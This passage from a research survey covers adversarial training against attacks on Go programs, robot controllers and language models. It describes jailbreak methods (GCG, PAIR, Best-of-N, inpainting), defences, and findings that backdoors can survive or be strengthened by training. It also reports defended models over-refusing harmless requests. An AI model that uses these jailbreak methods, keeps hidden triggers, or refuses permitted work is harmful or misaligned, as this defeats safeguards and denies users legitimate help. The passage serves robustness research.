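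This defence gave partial protection. The two separately trained adversaries easily beat the final victim at 512 visits but mostly failed when it searched more. The first won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits and had stopped improving. The original ring attack, by contrast, had quickly extended to high visit counts against undefended KataGo. The tenth-round adversary worked at high visit counts but took much more compute to train.

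The defence also made the program weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the final victim lost 66% of its games to the undefended version it had started from.

Some intermediate victims looked more robust than the final one because their own adversaries rarely beat them. Tseng and colleagues think those adversaries got stuck in training, since the tenth-round adversary beat every victim. A weak attack can therefore make a defence look more robust than it is in Go, as well as on images.

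#### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge a group's safety from local patterns, a method that fails when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer from scratch through self-play. It was weaker than KataGo but reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a fine-tuned version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

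This rules out convolution as the sole cause, but it doesn't show that the transformer can be exploited with little computation. Training its adversary took almost five times as much computation as training the transformer. Most of that had gone into training the original adversary, but the fine-tuning alone took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

#### What failed

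In principle, these results are compatible with the attack explanation. An inner search over all legal strategies would have found every ring and the gift attack, so the new adversaries are within the threat model, unlike artificial snow. But Tseng and colleagues had only enough computation to search a small part of what the rules allow. Each adversary started from the previous one, and all of them attacked rings. Training the adversaries already took 18 times as much computation as training the victims against them.

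The feature explanation fits the pattern of failures better. To people, the rings differ in minor ways and are equally easy to defend against. The victims had to learn each variation separately, which suggests that they never formed a general concept of a ring that can be captured, even after many attacked games in which recognizing the ring decided the result.

The transformer is only a weak test of whether better features would help, because a different architecture may still learn the same features. It learned from the same kind of self-play and made the same mistake. A more direct test would teach the network the missing concept, for example by training it to predict which rings can be captured, and then train new adversaries against it.

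### One magnitude or many

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, gives a narrower test of variety. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. At each moment, the attack shifts the robot's sensor readings by a Euclidean distance η, in the direction that most lowers the expected reward. They took an agent that already ran well and trained it further in three ways:

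- with the same η throughout
- with η drawn at random between zero and a maximum
- with η adapted to the situation, so that the attack is weaker at moments when a strong one would make the task hopeless

The adaptive version uses a second network to predict future reward for each η. It is designed to choose the largest η that still preserves a set fraction of the reward an attack could destroy. A fraction of 0.6 worked best.

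Agents trained against attacks of one magnitude were robust mainly at that magnitude and did worse against larger and smaller attacks. Training with random magnitudes made agents robust over a wider range, and training with adaptive magnitudes worked better still, including when there was no attack. These results come from one environment, with three training runs per setting and attacks only on the sensors.

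An agent that resists large shifts can still fail against smaller ones, probably because this attack always moves the readings by exactly η, so the agent never trains on smaller shifts. The single-step networks that failed at radii other than the one they were trained on had the same problem. Part of the benefit of varied magnitudes may therefore come from training on perturbations inside the allowed set, which PGD with a random start already does to some extent.

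Varying the size of the training perturbations also doesn't prepare a network for a different kind of attack. Kang and colleagues drew each perturbation's size at random between zero and a maximum radius, and their networks trained on per-pixel attacks still became less robust to other kinds of attack as that radius grew.

### Variety as a cause of its own

Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs need more diverse training, since defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust, and that developers could build this collection by finding attacks faster or by training against a population of opponents.

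If they are right, variety in the training attacks is an important cause that the choice between stronger attacks and better features leaves out. Variety is different from strength because an attack can come as close as possible to the worst change of one kind without ever trying another. It is also a property of the attacks rather than of the representation, although it can only work by changing what the network learns. In the linear example, adding a second attack moves the weak coordinates' weights from 0 to about 0.05, and the robustness then comes from those weights.

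There is still little evidence that training on varied attacks helps. Random magnitudes helped the running robot, and the learned noise for several norms helped on CIFAR-10 by an uncertain amount. But on ImageNet, training with two norms did no better than training with one, and a Go program trained against nine rounds of adversaries was still vulnerable to a tenth. Both failures involved less variety than the number of attacks suggests, because one norm seems to have dominated the other and every Go adversary used a ring. They are therefore stronger evidence against adding similar attacks than against adding very different ones.

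PixMix improved robustness to unforeseen attacks without adding any attack to training, which also complicates the case for variety. Varied images may provide some of the benefit expected from varied attacks. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving several networks the same total number of attack steps, varying the kinds of attack and the augmentation independently, and testing on kinds of attack that none of the networks had seen. It would also need to record how often each attack produced the training example, since an attack that never gives the highest loss adds no variety.

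## Language models: training on attacked prompts and on attacked activations

Attacks on language models are even harder to search exhaustively than attacks on Go programs. Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and most work on adversarial training of language models aims to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that obtain harmful answers anyway.

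Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. The training attack alters x to make ŷ as probable as possible, and the weight update then makes y more probable and ŷ less probable. Researchers report attack success instead of robust accuracy. Attack success is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, so lower is better.

### Why the inner problem is harder

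PGD can change a pixel by a tiny amount and add up many such changes, but an attack on text can only swap one token for another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to append ten tokens to a prompt. The standard attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist promising swaps, then runs the model on each and keeps the best. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that five steps of GCG take 2,565 forward passes through the model, while five steps of PGD take five. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely used set of harmful requests and attacks, reports that GCG takes 20 minutes to attack one prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters.

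Text also has no agreed radius, meaning a limit on how much an attack may change the input. A change of 8/255 per pixel usually leaves a picture's content intact, but adding "not" can reverse a request, and a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that an attack doesn't need to preserve the prompt's meaning, because a safe model should withhold the harmful answer whatever the prompt. The set of allowed attacks then includes every possible prompt.

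Methods that change numbers inside the model need a limit on the size of the change, and researchers choose it by trial. Xhonneux and colleagues set it to between 5% and 10% of the average size of a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model), depending on the model. Hu and colleagues removed the explicit limit and let the number of attack steps bound the change, so attack strength and the maximum size of the change can't be varied separately. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) states that strong perturbations distort the model's internal values and can degrade its answers, while weak ones are too easy for the model to resist.

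Counts of successful attacks are uncertain because another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimate that in some cases most of the successes their judge counted were false positives. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) finds that the ranking of seven models depends on the measure of success. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

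### Training on optimized prompts

Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, makes GCG affordable by reusing its results. It keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. At each of 500 training steps, it draws eight of them, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and updates the weights to reduce

−log(1 − p(ŷ | x′)) − log p(y | x′) + ordinary training loss

where x′ is the attacked prompt and p is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The first term pushes the model away from the harmful answer and the second pulls it towards a fixed refusal. The third, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. Every 50 steps, R2D2 restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

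GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the resulting model and 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of similar size with conventional safety training. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 40% success for PAIR against the R2D2 model. PAIR's greater success is weaker evidence of gradient masking than a similar gap between attacks would be for an image classifier, because PAIR and GCG search different kinds of prompts.

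The R2D2 model also refused many harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in its training data, including "Tell me a story". It seems to have learned, in part, to recognize how a request is phrased. Common capability tests did not reveal this because they leave out chat formatting, and the model refused harmless requests mostly when that formatting was present.

### Perturbing the embeddings

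Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search over tokens by attacking the embeddings, which can change continuously. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), finds

δ = arg max over ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε of log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ)

with ten sign steps, where E(x) is the list of embeddings and δᵢ the change to the i-th one. The weights then minimize

−log p(y | E(x) + δ) + log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ) + ordinary training loss

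Training a model to resist these perturbed embeddings also helped against real prompts, even though most of the embeddings don't correspond to any real token. With the same base architecture as R2D2's, CAT reduced PAIR's success rate to 10%, although PAIR still often succeeded on two other models.

A variant called CAPO does not need ordinary conversations for training. It measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer, and penalizes the squared difference between this increase and a fixed target. Going past the target also raises the loss, so the model is less likely to learn to refuse everything. One small model trained this way resisted every attack in the main tests, but these used only 40 requests, so a true attack success rate of up to about 7% is still plausible.

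Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. The p-value they give implies only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses theoretically why training on perturbed embeddings helps against attacked prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier theoretical result that training on the text of adversarial suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes quadratically longer.

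MixAT (2025) combines the two approaches. For some examples, it replaces x in CAT's objective with a prompt that a text attack has altered, then perturbs the embeddings of that prompt. Its running time is comparable to CAT's.

### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation deeper in the model. Write the model as g(f(x)), where f turns the prompt into activations at some layer and g turns those into an answer. Casper and colleagues (2024) used an untargeted attack, which makes the desired answer y as unlikely as possible:

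min over θ of max over δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted one, which steers the model towards a particular harmful answer:

δ = arg min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), ŷ )

The weight update then trains the model to give y despite δ. They perturbed four layers spread through the model, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt's token positions. In their tests, the untargeted version did about as well under some attacks and much worse under others.

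On Llama-3-8B, refusal training without any attack lowered GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9% but raised PAIR's from 8.9% to 14.3%. Training with attacks on both embeddings and activations lowered these rates to 0.9% and 3.3%, but it also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The training attacks helped, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attacking activations. On Llama 2, where Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding attacks alone, adding the activation attack gave the best average robustness with about the same amount of compute.

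A fixed target answer may limit what the model learns to resist. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) trains without one and reports broader coverage of harmful behaviors with no loss of usefulness.

### Redirecting representations without an attack

Zou and colleagues (2024) introduce circuit breakers, a method that changes a model's activations without using attacks in training. It compares the representation h(x) in the model being trained with the original model's h₀(x). On harmful text it minimizes max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))), which pushes the representation to at least 90° from the original. On ordinary text it minimizes ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖₂, which keeps the representation close to the original. The idea is that a model has to pass through certain internal states to produce a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, so disrupting those states should stop the answer.

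Like clustering training for images, this method controls the representations of its training texts and relies on the effect carrying over to attacked inputs.

### The methods on the same model

Hu and colleagues compared these approaches on Llama-3-8B, using 100 harmful requests. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt, and inpainting, in which a diffusion language model writes natural-sounding prompts likely to lead to a harmful answer. XSTest measures how often a model helps with harmless requests that sound dangerous:

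| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CAT (embeddings) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| LAT (activations) | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% | 63.6% |
| MixAT (prompts and embeddings) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
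| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| Generated prompts with CAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

(The circuit-breaker model had seen XSTest in training, so its score there means little.)

Hu and colleagues ran the experiments in the last two rows themselves. They argue that adversarial training leaves two separate errors. The inner search may miss the worst change to a given prompt, and the training prompts may cover too little of what people could write. Better embedding attacks reduce only the first error. To reduce the second, they had a diffusion model write 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior in the training data and kept the 16 most effective.

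The results separate the two causes unusually well. Training on either the embedding attack or the generated prompts alone lowered the success rate of the best attack per request from 100% to 88%, while training on both lowered it to 36%. On a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 18% after training on both and 93% after training on the embedding attack alone, but training on both lowered the model's score on a science test by almost five points. More varied prompts also helped, with Inpainting's success rate falling from 54% with one generated prompt per behavior to 22% with sixteen.

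However, the generated prompts come from the same kind of procedure as the inpainting attack, the attack on which the methods differ most. The test used different requests, but the advantage may still be smaller against natural prompts from another source. Choosing the most effective of 1,000 prompts is also a crude search for attacks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

#### False refusals

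How useful a defended model seems depends heavily on which harmless requests it is tested on. Llama-3-8B trained with LAT complied with 99.8% of the benign requests that Sheshadri and colleagues wrote, but scored 44.4% on XSTest. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports that it refused 99.6% of a harder set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Part of its robustness may therefore come from refusing anything that resembles a harmful request.

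#### Training cost

GCG makes training much slower, but estimates of how much vary widely. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes through the model as CAPO. Their count assumes 2,000 training steps, while Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps, which took 16 hours on eight GPUs. Sheshadri and colleagues count over 700 times as many passes for R2D2 as for LAT, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. Counting passes doesn't account for how well GCG's many candidate prompts run in parallel.

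### Whether activations give more lasting robustness

Sheshadri and colleagues give two reasons to expect latent adversarial training (LAT) to work better than training on attacked prompts. First, ordinary fine-tuning seems to suppress harmful abilities without removing them, so an unusual prompt can bring them back. Second, later layers represent a prompt more abstractly than its tokens do, so one perturbation to those layers may correspond to many differently worded prompts.

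A simple argument supports the second reason. Every prompt affects the answer through the activations. If a model stays safe for every change to f(x) of length at most ε, it is safe against every prompt x′ for which ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ε, including prompts nobody has thought of. But the guarantee requires an exact inner maximum, and it does not cover prompts that move the activations further than ε. The allowed set also contains activations that no prompt can produce, and training the model to resist those may make it less useful for no benefit.

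The best support for latent adversarial training (LAT), which attacks activations, comes from failures other than jailbreaks. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger, so attacks on the prompt may never find it. Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training on prompts can strengthen a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT made backdoor removal more effective, even when the trigger was unknown. LAT also slowed a model's relearning of knowledge it had been trained to forget, which suggests that LAT did more than hide the knowledge.

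The evidence on whether LAT resists jailbreaks better than CAT is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, LAT did no better than CAT against any attack, though they had tuned the settings on CAT and the gaps are small for a test of only 100 requests. On the same base model, Le and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests against LAT and 26% against CAT. But LAT's training set had 4,500 harmful examples to CAT's 500, which could explain the difference.

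He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, also favor LAT. They trained three language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and measured how often GCG could change a correct answer:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 58% | 35% | 19% |
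| CAT | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| LAT | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Low-rank LAT | 15% | 26% | 33% |

LAT updated all of each model's weights, while CAT updated less than 1% as many parameters, so the two methods again differ in more than the layer they attack. R2D2 took 5 to 22 times as much computation per step as LAT, and He and colleagues note that more rounds might have improved it.

Defences that act on activations have not proved durable against new attacks either. At least one later attack has bypassed nearly all the protection of both LAT and circuit breakers. This is evidence against the hope that perturbing activations during training covers prompts nobody anticipated. It doesn't show that activations are a worse place to attack during training, because CAT fared about as badly.

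### Low-rank defences and personality traits

He and colleagues' low-rank version leaves the original weights alone and trains only a small correction at one layer:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here h is the activation at one token, and Rh is the vector of its coordinates along a few chosen directions. The correction replaces those coordinates with Wh + b and leaves everything else unchanged. It has at most about 0.02% as many trainable parameters as the model. Combined with an attack that takes less computation, it reduced computation per step by 29.6% on average compared with full LAT, with some loss of robustness on all three models.

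The correction's effect depends on where it is applied. On Pythia, correcting only the last token left GCG with a 61% success rate, while correcting the last 20 reduced it to 26%. Correcting near the end of the model also worked poorly, probably because the attack's effect had already spread through the earlier layers. A small change to the representation in the middle of an otherwise unchanged model was enough to stop most attacks, which is some evidence that robustness can reside in intermediate representations.

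Le and colleagues kept LAT's attack but used training data with no harmful requests. They trained the model to agree with 45 statements about good character, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 about traits such as malice, while the attack on its activations pushed it towards the opposite answer. Training took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 for ordinary LAT.

On Llama 3, this lowered GCG's success rate from 27% to 0% and PAIR's from 25% to 3%, close to LAT's results. The model scored 73.7% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 45.8% for LAT and 75.4% for the undefended model. Reversing the statements' targets made the model more vulnerable to most attacks, so the content of the statements matters.

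On Llama 2, the method lowered GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%, and PAIR's from 15% to 11%. A version tuned for robustness lowered GCG's to 16%, but compliance with harmless requests fell from 78% to 60%. Even on Llama 3, the normal version refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts that look harmful. Le and colleagues also report that the method generalizes to unseen kinds of harm, with errors falling from 6.9% to 2.6%, but in that test they compared it only with the undefended model. The method may provide most of LAT's benefit with little compute on some models, but two models are too few to tell which.

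### Model size and the balance between attack and defence

Without adversarial training, a larger language model isn't reliably harder to attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. On film-review classification, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, increasing the model's size more than fiftyfold made it easier to attack. Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within families of chat models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

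Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds, adding 200 newly attacked examples to the training pool each time. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or improved. The robustness also held against a stronger version of the training attack, which meets the first part of the standard for durable robustness. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness.

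Training against GCG protected well against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text to the end of the prompt. When the attacker placed the added text slightly earlier, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. No model was reliably protected when the text came at the very beginning.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of examples after a given amount of adversarial training. For each model size, the relation was roughly

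attack computation ∝ (training computation)^s, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, a hundred times as much training would make the attack take only ten times as much compute. So if both sides double their compute, the attacker gains. But the curve shifts in the defender's favor as models grow, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could take less compute than attack for large enough models. They are extrapolating from classifiers attacked with GCG, and a training attack that uses less compute, such as LAT's, or a better attack at test time could change the curve.

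Commercial models haven't reached that point. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful goals. All three resisted most attacks, and fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies still succeeded when sustained, and newer versions weren't always more robust. The study tested finished models, so it can't show how much any adversarial training contributed.

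### Which image results carry over

Attack strength seems to matter in a similar way in both fields. He and colleagues computed the training attack for low-rank LAT on a copy of Pythia with some of its neurons removed, and left the rest of the training unchanged. GCG succeeded 26% of the time when the copy was complete, 33% when they had removed the least important quarter of the neurons, and 89% when they had removed half. Removing a random quarter gave 95%, hardly better than no defence. Here too, training against an attack that is too weak is nearly useless, but a slightly imperfect attack raises GCG's success rate by only a few points.

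Xhonneux and colleagues found that with CAPO, one large attack step gave about the same robustness as ten smaller ones, with slightly worse usefulness. Fine-tuning in the same way without an attack gave no robustness, but that result isn't general, since Sheshadri and colleagues got some robustness from refusal training alone with another model and more harmful examples. One-step training evidently didn't collapse here, but Xhonneux and colleagues tested it with attacks that search over text, and nobody has checked systematically whether catastrophic overfitting occurs in language models at larger radii.

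Broader training data also helps language models, at least in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and robustness still transfers poorly to attacks of a different kind. It is harder to say whether language models also show robust overfitting, because most of these studies fine-tune an existing model only briefly.

The work on language models has no direct counterpart to the experiments that located robustness inside image classifiers. One could adapt Shafahi and colleagues' retraining experiment to a language model trained with LAT by freezing its early layers, retraining the later ones on ordinary conversations and refusals, and repeating the attacks. If the robustness survived, LAT would have changed how the model represents a harmful request, whereas if it disappeared, LAT would mainly have changed how the later layers respond to that representation.
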